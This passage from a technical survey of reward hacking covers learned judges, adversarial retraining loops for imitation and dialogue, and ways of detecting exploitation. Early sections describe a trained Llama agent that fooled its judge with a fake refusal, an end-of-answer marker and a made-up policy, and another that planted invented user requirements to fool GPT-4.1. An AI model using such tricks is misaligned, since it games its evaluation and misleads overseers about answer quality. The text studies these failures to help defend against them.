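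Reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem, but only if they had first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. Agents trained by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions did better and better according to gpt-oss-120b. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training gave little hint of this difference:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 is perfect) | Agents' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
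|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, immediate score, with a marking scheme for each question | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, not copied | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning, copied | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, copied | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. Agreement on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how a judge will score the unusual answers that training produces.

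The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that Llama-3.1-8B had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b as well. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it refused and wrote that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then inserted a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and added praise for the refusal and a made-up policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. Gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, judged that the answer contained nothing adversarial, and gave it a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the agent's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

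The judges already had instructions to treat any answer crafted to get a high score as very poor. Adding instructions aimed at this trick didn't help. The agent's scores from gpt-oss-120b improved only slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, which suggests that the agent needed a long search to find the strategy. In a shorter experiment, the reasoning judge might have seemed safe.

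This is a different kind of exploitation from the strange speech in *Echo-N1*. Wang, Tian and colleagues distinguish between exaggerating surface features that a judge scores highly, such as length or politeness, and manipulating the judge itself. The Llama agent did the second by writing text that gpt-oss-120b wrongly treated as part of its instructions. This also fits the description of adversarial Goodhart, although nothing in the experiment shows that the agent planned to deceive, since reinforcement learning could teach the trick just by rewarding it whenever it appeared.

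The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama agent scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3 at 92.4, but only 39.1 on difficult technical questions. Liu and colleagues then trained a version with a judge that compared pairs of answers, and it scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on the technical questions. This version supplemented the user's request with requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and mark the other answer down for missing them.

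The judges had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so it is unsurprising that they shared a weakness with it. GPT-4.1's errors are stronger evidence that an exploit can carry over between judges, although OpenAI made both models. The other two small models did not do as well on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer judges may be harder to fool. Nobody asked human readers, who would presumably have noticed that the essay was missing.

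## Retraining the judge as the agent learns

An exploit keeps earning reward from a fixed judge because the developers never train the judge on the exploit. They can instead retrain the judge as they go, so that whatever the agent has just learned to do joins the judge's examples of non-human behaviour. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The agent produces a batch of behaviour.
2. The developers train the discriminator to tell that batch from human examples.
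3. The algorithm updates the agent, with the new discriminator's score as the reward.
4. The updated agent produces another batch, and the loop starts again.

In the three-behaviour example, humans do $a$, $b$ and $c$ 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the time, and training against a frozen judge led the agent to do $a$ every time. A judge retrained on that agent scores $a$ at 0.33 and both $b$ and $c$ at 1, since only humans do them. Further training with these scores as the reward therefore makes the agent do $a$ less often.

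The push works only if the agent still sometimes tries $b$ or $c$. If it never does, every attempt in a group scores 0.33, every advantage is zero, and the agent does not change. The new scores also don't reflect that humans do $b$ four times as often as $c$. If the agent switched to $c$ every time, the best fresh judge could spot it 95 per cent of the time instead of 75.

### Where the loop settles

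If the agent matches humans exactly, the ideal judge gives 0.5 to everything. Every behaviour then earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any change in the agent. For an agent that does all three behaviours at least occasionally, this happens only when it matches humans exactly. The scores are equal only if $p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{agent}}$ is the same for every behaviour, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that ratio must be 1.

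Whether the agent gets there depends on how far it moves between retrainings. If it always switches entirely to the highest-scoring behaviour, it never settles. For example, it might jump from $a$ to $b$. The next judge would then score $b$ at 0.29 and the other two behaviours at 1, so the agent would jump again.

A KL penalty can shorten the steps if the developers measure it from the agent's latest version instead of its original one. With the log-ratio as the reward and a penalty of $\lambda = 2$, the formula for the best strategy makes each new probability proportional to $\sqrt{p_{\text{agent}}\,p_{\text{human}}}$. With an ideal judge retrained each time, the agent moves as follows:

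| Round | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Retrained judge's scores for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Best fresh judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.71, 0.67, 0.14 | 75% |
| 1 | 37% | 34% | 29% | 0.57, 0.54, 0.26 | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 38% | 18% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.36 | 54% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% | 13% | 0.51, 0.51, 0.43 | 52% |

Each round multiplies the logarithm of $p_{\text{agent}}/p_{\text{human}}$ by $1 - 1/\lambda$, apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent would match humans after one round. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the logarithm changes sign each round, so the agent keeps alternating between its starting mix and a mix of about 60, 39 and 1 per cent. With a smaller penalty $\lambda$, the swings grow each round.

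Real judges are less accurate than this one, and real agents move less predictably. *Generalizing GANs* (Groß, Gu and colleagues, 2017) lists two problems that such loops share with older methods that evolve two populations of programs against each other. In cycling, one side loses a solution and later rediscovers it. In disengagement, one side gets so far ahead that the contest no longer shows which of the other side's attempts are better.

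### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the loop to agents that act in a physical environment. Their method needs recordings of an expert but no reward for the task itself. With $D$ as the judge's probability that the expert produced an action (they define it the other way round), the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\; E_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \eta H(\pi).$$

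Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $s$ is its situation and $a$ is its action. $H$ measures how varied its actions are, and $\eta$ sets how much that variety counts. Maximising over $D$ trains the discriminator in the usual way. Minimising over $\pi$ makes the agent as hard as possible for the best judge to recognise.

Without the variety term, the best judge's value is lowest, at $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$, when the agent matches the expert exactly. The excess over that minimum is proportional to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. In the three-behaviour example, the value is −1.09 for the original agent and −0.95 for the agent that always does $a$. The second agent is therefore further from human by this measure, although the best fresh judge is right 75 per cent of the time against either. This is because the second agent never does $b$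 or $c$, so either behaviour must have come from a human.

The judge scores one pair of situation and action at a time, not a whole recording. Ho and Ermon justify this with an earlier theorem that, for agents whose choices depend only on the current situation, matching how often each pair occurs means matching the policy. But people also act on what they remember. A player who avoids a path after finding it blocked would fit the theorem only if the description of the situation included that discovery.

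Each round consists of one small update to the judge and one update to the agent, with a limit on how far the agent can move in KL divergence. Ho and Ermon set this limit because their estimates of the best direction for the agent's update were noisy.

They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while an agent trained only to copy the recorded actions never got beyond 60 per cent. Copying worked better on one task, reaching for a target. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers measured task performance, so the results don't show whether a fresh judge or a person could have told agent and expert apart. The robot-arm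 experiment showed that retraining also doesn't stop a judge from using irrelevant cues.

### Adversarial training for dialogue

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) used the loop to train a chatbot on film subtitles. They updated the discriminator five times for each update to the chatbot. The chatbot's reward was the probability the discriminator gave that a reply was human.

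Giving a whole reply a single reward can penalise the wrong words. If someone asks the chatbot's name and it answers "I don't know", the word "I" should not be penalised, because a good answer such as "I am John" also starts with it. The researchers therefore also scored unfinished replies by having the chatbot complete each one five times and averaging the scores of the completed replies.

With the discriminator's reward alone, training broke down after a few hours, and the chatbot gave ever lower probabilities to real human replies. Li, Monroe and colleagues explain this as a case of disengagement, in which the chatbot happens to get worse and the discriminator then recognises all its replies as machine-generated. The chatbot can learn from the low scores that its replies are bad, but not what a good one would look like, and it is very unlikely to find one by chance. They fixed this by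 alternating the discriminator's reward with direct training on human replies, which would also help the agent that has stopped doing $b$ and $c$.

They evaluated the chatbot with a separately trained judge. Low accuracy could simply mean that the judge was poor, so they first tested candidate judges on four problems with known answers. A perfect judge should be right 50 per cent of the time when both sets of dialogues come from humans or both from machines. It should be right 100 per cent of the time when one set consists of random utterances, or when each reply has been swapped for the line that followed it. The judge they used missed these targets by 19 percentage points on average.

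The judge mistook the best adversarially trained chatbot for a human in 9.8 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent for the ordinary chatbot choosing its likeliest words. The judge's errors on easy tests were so large that these results are weak evidence for such a small difference. The ordinary chatbot reached 37.2 per cent when it picked words at random according to their probabilities, but many of those replies were incoherent, as a further test showed. A classifier could tell the random-sampling chatbot's replies from randomly chosen human ones only 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95.2 per cent for the adversarially trained chatbot's.

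Human judges preferred the adversarially trained chatbot's replies to an earlier system's in 62 per cent of comparisons and the earlier system's in 18 per cent, but they were asked which reply was better, not which was more human. *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* (2017), an early study of discriminators as evaluators, acknowledges having no evidence that a model that fools the discriminator more often would also do better with people.

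### Keeping old exploits in the training data

A judge retrained only on the agent's latest behaviour can stop detecting earlier exploits. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, wanted a judge that resists exploitation, and used a dialogue model only to attack it. In each round they trained the dialogue model to fool the judge, then retrained the judge on replies from all rounds so far. They reset the dialogue model each round because, once it had learned to write gibberish, it was hard to retrain to write proper sentences.

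An early attacker fooled the judge with a reply that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". After about 30 rounds, the judge's accuracy stayed above 75 per cent against new attacks. The table compares this judge with one trained once and one retrained only on the latest attack.

| Source of the machine replies | Trained once | Retrained on latest attack | Retrained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
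| Hardest set of trained attacks | 51.8% | 41.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3, likeliest words | 69.9% | 78.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, random sampling | 46.0% | 58.9% | 62.6% |
| Copying a line from the conversation | 97.7% | 81.6% | 96.7% |

The judge retrained only on the latest attack did worse than chance on some earlier attacks. Its attacker was also not reset between rounds, so forgetting may not explain the whole difference. Even the best judge performed poorly on GPT-3's randomly sampled replies, which were not used in its training.

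The three-behaviour example shows why old data helps. Suppose half of the judge's agent examples come from the agent that always does $a$ and half from the original agent. The judge now scores $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0.45, 0.80 and 0.25, so the agent learns to do $b$ more often instead of returning to its original overuse of $c$.

Old data can also bias the judge. If half of the examples always came from the original agent, the judge would keep penalising $c$ after the agent had stopped overusing it. The agent would settle at about 58 per cent $a$, 42 per cent $b$ and no $c$, and a fresh judge could spot it 55 per cent of the time. This bias fades if the developers draw the older half from the whole of training and the agent has been improving.

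### Judges that can ask questions

In *Turing learning*, Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) developed a version of the loop with populations of imitators and judges. An imitator's reward is the share of judges it misleads. A judge's reward is the average of its accuracy on genuine examples and its accuracy on imitations. The researchers used it to work out, from movement alone, the rules that robots in a swarm were following. They point out that an imitator can't learn any feature of the original that doesn't affect what the judge receives. The *Echo-N1* chatbot had this problem when its judge received replies without the conversation, and retraining that judge would not have helped.

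Some features of an agent's behaviour appear only under certain conditions. Groß and colleagues tested this on a simple artificial agent with four internal states, each with its own speed, and let the judge set a stimulus to low or high. A high stimulus moves the agent from the first state to the second with a 10 per cent chance per step. The agent then drops straight back unless the stimulus changes immediately, and the third state works the same way. To observe all four speeds, a judge has to react to each change of state as it happens.

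Groß and colleagues ran the loop 20 times with interactive judges, which chose the stimulus, and 20 times with each of two kinds of passive judge, for which the stimulus switched at random about once every ten steps. With random switching, the agent leaves the second state immediately nine times in ten. Only the imitators trained by interactive judges learned all the agent's settings accurately. In a second experiment, interactive judges also helped a simulated robot infer the positions of its own sensors. The researchers caution that interaction won't help with every problem, and they had designed the first agent so that interaction would be necessary.

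Turing's interrogator could also ask questions, returning to an inconsistency or dropping a line of questioning that led nowhere. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on detecting machine-written text, contrasts the interrogator with a detector, which has only the evidence in the finished text. Devlin and colleagues suggested the same remedy for their game judges, but nobody has used an interrogating judge to train the chat agents described here. The judge in the largest recent experiment with the retraining loop reads finished conversations.

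### UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues observe that researchers had largely abandoned this kind of adversarial training for language models. They revived it to train UserLM-2.0, a user simulator that has to convey what a user wants over several messages while writing like a real person. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant.

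The discriminator is ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter language model. It receives the user's messages and a summary of what the user wants. The researchers left out the assistant's messages because the real and simulated conversations involved different assistants, whose styles revealed which conversations were real. They retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of the training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training, including the discriminator's original data.

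The reward for a conversation is

$$r = \text{quality} \times (\text{coverage} + \text{naturalness} + \text{termination}).$$

- Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise.
- Coverage is the share of the user's goals that the messages convey, according to a prompted judge.
- Naturalness is the discriminator's yes-or-no verdict, which counts as 1 or 0.
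- Termination is 0.2 for ending the conversation once the messages have conveyed every goal, −0.2 for ending it too early, and 0 for never ending it.

The maximum is 2.2. A conversation that conveys everything and ends properly earns 1.2 even if it doesn't fool the discriminator, while one that fools the discriminator but conveys nothing and ends early earns 0.8. To stop the simulator from getting credit for coverage by reciting its instructions, the researchers gave it only a vague summary and checked coverage against a more detailed list.

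In early experiments with a fixed discriminator, the simulator got the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. Gul and colleagues then trained full versions with different naturalness rewards. They count a conversation as natural if any of three judges gives it a score of at least 0.5. The judges are a discriminator trained afresh for that simulator, a general discriminator trained on conversations from all the simulators, and Pangram, the commercial detector. The table gives this pass rate and each judge's average score.

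| Version | Pass rate | Own discriminator | General discriminator | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Prompted judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| Prompted judge, picking the real one of two | 24.5% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 |
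| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Retrained, no coverage or termination reward | 81.2% | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

The evidence strongly favors retraining the judge over freezing it. UserLM-2.0, which retrains its discriminator, scored much better than the fixed-discriminator version with all three judges. Training with the fixed discriminator or either prompted judge made the simulator easier to detect than training with no naturalness reward.

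The evidence against prompted judges is narrower, because the two in this experiment were weak. Both used Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning. On the examples the researchers used to choose the prompts, one judge picked the real conversation 71 per cent of the time, and the other missed the intended rating by 1.2 points on average. The judge behind Turing-RL is more than 40 times as large, so these results are little evidence of how it would have done.

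### Looking behind the 71.8 per cent

The pass rate is generous because a conversation needs to fool only one judge. If three judges each accepted a third of conversations independently, 70 per cent would pass. The rate can also rise while most of the judges get better at spotting the simulator. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate from 68.2 to 71.8 per cent. Pangram's score also rose, but the general discriminator's score fell from 50.7 to 36.1, and the score from the simulator's own discriminator fell from 25.3 to 9.4. This last score fell whether the user had one goal or seven.

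An average of 9.4 means that at most 18.8 per cent of the conversations reached 0.5 with that discriminator, so it caught at least four in five. $TV$ is at least the difference between a judge's average scores for real and simulated conversations. For UserLM-2.0 the difference is about 0.87, so the best judge would be right at least 93 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 85 per cent for the simulator before reinforcement learning. Both figures are approximate, because the 96.4 for real users is an average over the discriminators for all the simulators.

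Some of the loss may come from the rest of the reward. Reinforcement learning raised average coverage from 76 to 88 per cent, and a simulator that conveys every goal may sound less like a casual user. The version with no naturalness reward was easier for all three judges to detect than UserLM-2.0, which supports this explanation. Retraining the discriminator seems to have limited the damage from training for the task.

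Task training is probably not the whole explanation, though. The version trained without the coverage and termination rewards had the highest pass rate of any simulator, at 81.2 per cent, yet its own discriminator gave it only 2.7. That score may be low because the simulator ended only 30 per cent of its conversations. Rarely ending conversations can't explain the fall for UserLM-2.0, which ended them more often after reinforcement learning than before.

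The appendix contains more direct evidence of exploitation. Gul and colleagues tested the discriminator from each stage of training on conversations from every stage. The simulator learned to fool each new discriminator and continued to fool the older ones, while each retrained discriminator recognised the conversations from earlier stages. Keeping old data seems to have prevented forgetting, but the simulator was still finding ways to fool each discriminator that the next one could detect. The discriminator was retrained only about six times in 156 steps, whereas the judge built by Gao, Zhang and colleagues needed about 30 rounds to become stable. A longer run might have brought the simulator closer to real users, or the simulator and discriminator might have kept adapting to each other without making the simulator more realistic.

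In some respects UserLM-2.0 became more like real users. The share of its messages that conveyed none of the user's goals fell from 18.6 to 4.3 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for real users, and it repeated itself about as often as they did. But it needed a median of 59 words to convey each goal, up from 54 before reinforcement learning, while real users needed 34. Its message lengths and turn counts stayed fairly close to those of real users throughout training, unlike those of the versions trained with fixed or prompted judges. The researchers used these two measures to choose which saved copy of the model to release, so a close match on them in the final simulator is partly a result of selection.

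Human ratings of how natural the finished simulators were could help settle which of the three judges to trust, but neither the paper nor its appendices report any. The only manual naturalness scores are those the researchers gave some sample conversations while writing a prompted judge's instructions. They avoided human evaluation because it is expensive and depends on how well the raters can recognise machine text. Without it, Pangram's higher score could mean that people would find UserLM-2.0 more human, or only that UserLM-2.0 had moved away from the assistant-like writing that Pangram learned to detect.

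## Detecting exploitation from scores and behaviour

Retraining the judge reduces exploitation but doesn't end it, so developers still need to detect it. A rising reward isn't enough evidence, because the reward also rises when the agent improves without exploiting the judge.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone can't show whether a fixed pass/fail judge is passing bad replies. The judge's verdicts are the same whether every reply it passes is good or some are bad, so training leaves the same record of replies, rewards and updates. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases, and more verdicts from the same judge won't help.

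The proof allows for any pattern of errors, but developers usually know something about what people do and don't write. The checks below all use outside information of this kind, such as a second judge, fresh human examples or an agent that people already trust.

### A judge that never supplies the reward

A held-out judge scores the agent's output at intervals during training, and developers compare its scores with the training judge's. Some gap will open even when the agent is really improving. In the earlier example, a judge whose errors vary as much as true quality picks the best of 100 attempts. That judge gives the chosen attempt an average score of 3.55, while a second judge with unrelated errors gives it 1.77. Its true quality also averages 1.77, so the improvement is real but smaller than the first judge's score suggests. A held-out score that levels off or falls while the training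 score keeps rising is a better warning sign than the gap itself.

It is hard to find two judges with unrelated errors. If the two share half of their error variance, the second judge gives the winner a score of 2.66, which overstates the improvement by half.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of second judge matters. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again varying only the seed, to get 25 reward models. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when one of them picked the best of several outputs, reward models from a different pretrained copy scored its picks significantly lower than reward models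 from the same copy did. A held-out judge built on the same base model as the training judge will therefore miss some of the exploitation.

Shared training data causes a similar problem. The researchers checked their reinforcement learning runs with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a general model prompted to compare answers. PaLM 2's comparisons revealed more exploitation than the larger reward model did. Even a judge from another source can fail, since the Llama agent's trick of inventing a policy also worked on judges it had not trained against.

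Human judges are the most independent check, but they are expensive. When they are right about half the time, measuring their accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 judgments, so they can test only a few saved copies of the agent. Developers should avoid choosing the final copy by its held-out score, because that selects for the held-out judge's errors and they would then need another judge to check the result.

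### Scores above those of real people

If an agent is indistinguishable from people, any judge, however bad, will give both the same average score in the same situations. A higher average for the agent is therefore evidence that it differs from people in some way. The cap in Turing-RL's reward is based on this reasoning, which also means the check takes unusually little work, because developers need only run the training judge on some new human examples.

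As with UserLM-2.0, the difference between the averages gives a lower bound on $TV$. The agent that always does $a$ averages 0.71 from its frozen judge and humans average 0.64, so a fresh judge could be right at least 54 per cent of the time. Comparing the full spread of scores gives a higher bound. The agent gets the top score every time and humans get it half the time, so $TV$ is at least 0.5 and a fresh judge could be right at least 75 per cent of the time. In this example, both of these figures are exact.

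The human examples have to be new to the judge. An agent scoring 0.8 on the discriminator that had memorised block positions would appear less human than the original demonstrations but more human than new ones. The people and the agent also have to be in matching situations, or their average scores may differ because they were discussing different subjects.

An agent whose score rises from far below the human average to slightly above it may be more human-like than when it started, so an above-human score doesn't show that training has made the agent worse. A below-human score doesn't rule out exploitation either, because an agent can exploit the judge for a long time before its score reaches the human average.

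### A fresh discriminator

A third check is to train a new discriminator to distinguish the agent's latest output from human examples, then measure its accuracy on held-out examples. If that accuracy stays level or rises while the training judge's score goes up, the agent is probably exploiting the judge. Gul and colleagues used this method, with a separate discriminator for each simulator, to show that UserLM-2.0 had become easier to recognise.

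The discriminator can detect exploits that no existing judge was trained to recognise, but low accuracy may only mean that the discriminator is weak. To compare stages of training fairly, developers need to keep its design and the number of examples the same. Otherwise, it may become more accurate simply because it has more data.

High accuracy can also be uninformative. If an irrelevant cue, such as the pause at the end of human game recordings, makes the discriminator 99 per cent accurate from the first day of training, its accuracy can barely rise when the agent finds a new exploit. Developers can cut the cue from the recordings if they find it, or make the task harder by giving the discriminator shorter excerpts.

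### Drift in length, format and variety

Counting simple features of an agent's output is easier than training a discriminator, and it often shows what the agent has learned to exaggerate. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked such features while they trained models to be helpful or to summarise text. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of answers contained lists, both among those people preferred and among those they rejected. By the end of training, roughly 50 per cent of the model's own answers did. When models were trained for summary quality, their summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When models were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors in them.

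For a user simulator, the equivalent statistics include message length, number of turns and variety of replies. They should be compared with real users' figures, because a simulator that starts out too wordy ought to become less so. The fixed-judge version of UserLM-2.0, for example, drifted towards longer messages and fewer turns.

One common measure of variety is entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. In the three-behaviour example, entropy is 1.36 bits for humans and 0 for the agent that always does $a$, which is a clear warning sign. But before training, the agent's entropy was 1.37 bits, almost the same as for humans, even though a fresh judge could already spot the agent 75 per cent of the time because its behaviours were in the wrong proportions.

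Statistics like these are suited to detecting the surface exploits described earlier, such as padding. Wang, Tian and colleagues also describe exploits in which a fabricated argument earns the same score as a valid one, and the fabricated argument need not be any longer. Tracking more statistics helps but also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent statistics, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

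Another approach looks for drift in the reward itself. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a detector that uses ten features of the reward, including its average, variance, trend and number of sudden jumps. The Isolation Forest algorithm scores each case by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores in the training data, so about a tenth of that data would trigger an alarm. A sudden jump in reward is worth investigating, but it could also mean that the agent has learned something useful.

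### Disagreement within a group of judges

Developers can also score each output with several judges and treat disagreement as a warning. An agent that exploits one judge's mistake should get a high score from that judge and lower scores from the others.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built disagreement into the reward. They trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$. One was the mean, another was the lowest score, and the third was

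$$R = \text{mean}(R_i) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(R_i),$$

which penalises outputs on which the models disagree. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger "gold" model provided the labels and the final verdict.

When the researchers selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, the improvement was 70 to 75 per cent. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores prevented the usual decline in gold score. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely.

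Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using real people's preferences. When an ensemble built from different pretrained copies chose the best of several summaries, its choice beat the original model's summary 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble that shared one copy and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. Disagreement among the ensemble's members also grew during reinforcement learning, as it must if it is to warn of exploitation. But every member rewarded the lists, the padding and the missing numbers, so the ensemble gave no warning of them.

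This is because disagreement measures only the errors that judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set this out for $J$ judges whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$:

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

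The first quantity is the error that remains for the agent to exploit after averaging. The second is all that developers can observe. With five judges and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Correlation between judges' errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Judges that share the same errors can agree closely even when the risk of exploitation is greatest. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five judges reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent judges would.

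Scores alone aren't enough to measure the error that all the judges share. If an output's true quality were one point lower and every judge overrated it by one point more, the scores would be the same. An outside estimate of quality is also needed, but Afrin and Shihab show that random error in that estimate can't be distinguished from error shared by all the judges. They avoid this problem by using two outside estimates with unrelated errors, preferably from different kinds of source. For human-likeness, those could be a panel of people and a fresh discriminator, which are more likely to have unrelated errors than two similar language models.

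### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compares agents of different sizes rather than judges. In one of its traffic simulations, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, which kept the other cars moving fast but left the agent's own passengers stuck. The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew, so extrapolating from the smaller agents would not have predicted it.

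In the Polynomaly detection task, a detector gets a trusted agent, which people have checked and found acceptable, and has to decide which of a set of other agents are problematic. One of the researchers who created the task labelled the agents by their true performance and left out the ambiguous ones.

The baseline detectors run each unknown agent and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities that it and the trusted agent would give to each possible action in that situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. An agent's anomaly score is either the average or the range of these differences over the run.

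The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic agent gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50 per cent.

| Task and fault in the reward | Agents (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | Best F1 of the three | F1 from flagging every agent |
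|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| COVID rules, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% | 0.923 | 0.632 |

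Each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and none was best on every task. The F1 scores overstate performance, partly because the researchers report each detector's score at its best possible threshold. On the first task, flagging every agent as problematic would have scored just as well. The AUROC figures are also imprecise. The COVID task has six problematic agents and seven acceptable ones, giving only 42 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the result by more than two points.

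Pan and colleagues presented these detectors as a starting point. Adapting them to human-likeness is harder because the natural reference is a person, and a recording shows what the person did but not how likely they were to act differently. Developers would have to train a model on recordings of people and use it as the trusted agent, so any errors in how it models people would affect the detector.

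### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model converts each reply into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, before scoring it. Unusual replies may stand out in this representation even if their scores look ordinary. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model that learns to keep the information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest, and argues that this makes exploitation easier to detect.

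The Cluster Separation Index, an alarm for exploitation, groups the trained agent's replies by their representations. It multiplies the distance from each group's centre to the nearest reply from before reinforcement learning by the size of the group, then adds up the results. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and stayed high. Its developers acknowledge that the index responds with some delay and requires running the agent on a separate set of prompts.

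The successor to this work replaces the index with a statistical test. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, calculate how far a reply's representation $s$ is from those of the original model:

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the original representations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. Dividing by this variation means that a small move counts for a lot in a direction where the original replies hardly differed. If the original representations follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a known distribution (chi-squared), and the test flags replies so far out that fewer than 1 per cent of the original ones should be. With two dimensions, the threshold would be a $d^2$ of 9.2. The share of flagged replies is the alarm for the whole run.

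Across four language models and 15 datasets, the replies that GPT-4 labelled as exploitative were clear outliers. During training with an ordinary reward model, the flagged share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. However, GPT-4 checked for known faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so any exploit it missed would have counted as normal. The researchers also trimmed extreme cases from the original replies to make the distribution closer to Gaussian. That probably makes $\Sigma$ too small, which would push the true false-alarm rate on ordinary replies above 1 per cent. Outliers in ordinary reward models did not reliably indicate exploitation, so developers need to train a special reward model to use this alarm.

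The test has a more basic weakness when applied to human-likeness. An agent that always gives the same typical reply could sit at the centre of the original distribution, where $d^2$ is zero, so the test would never flag it.

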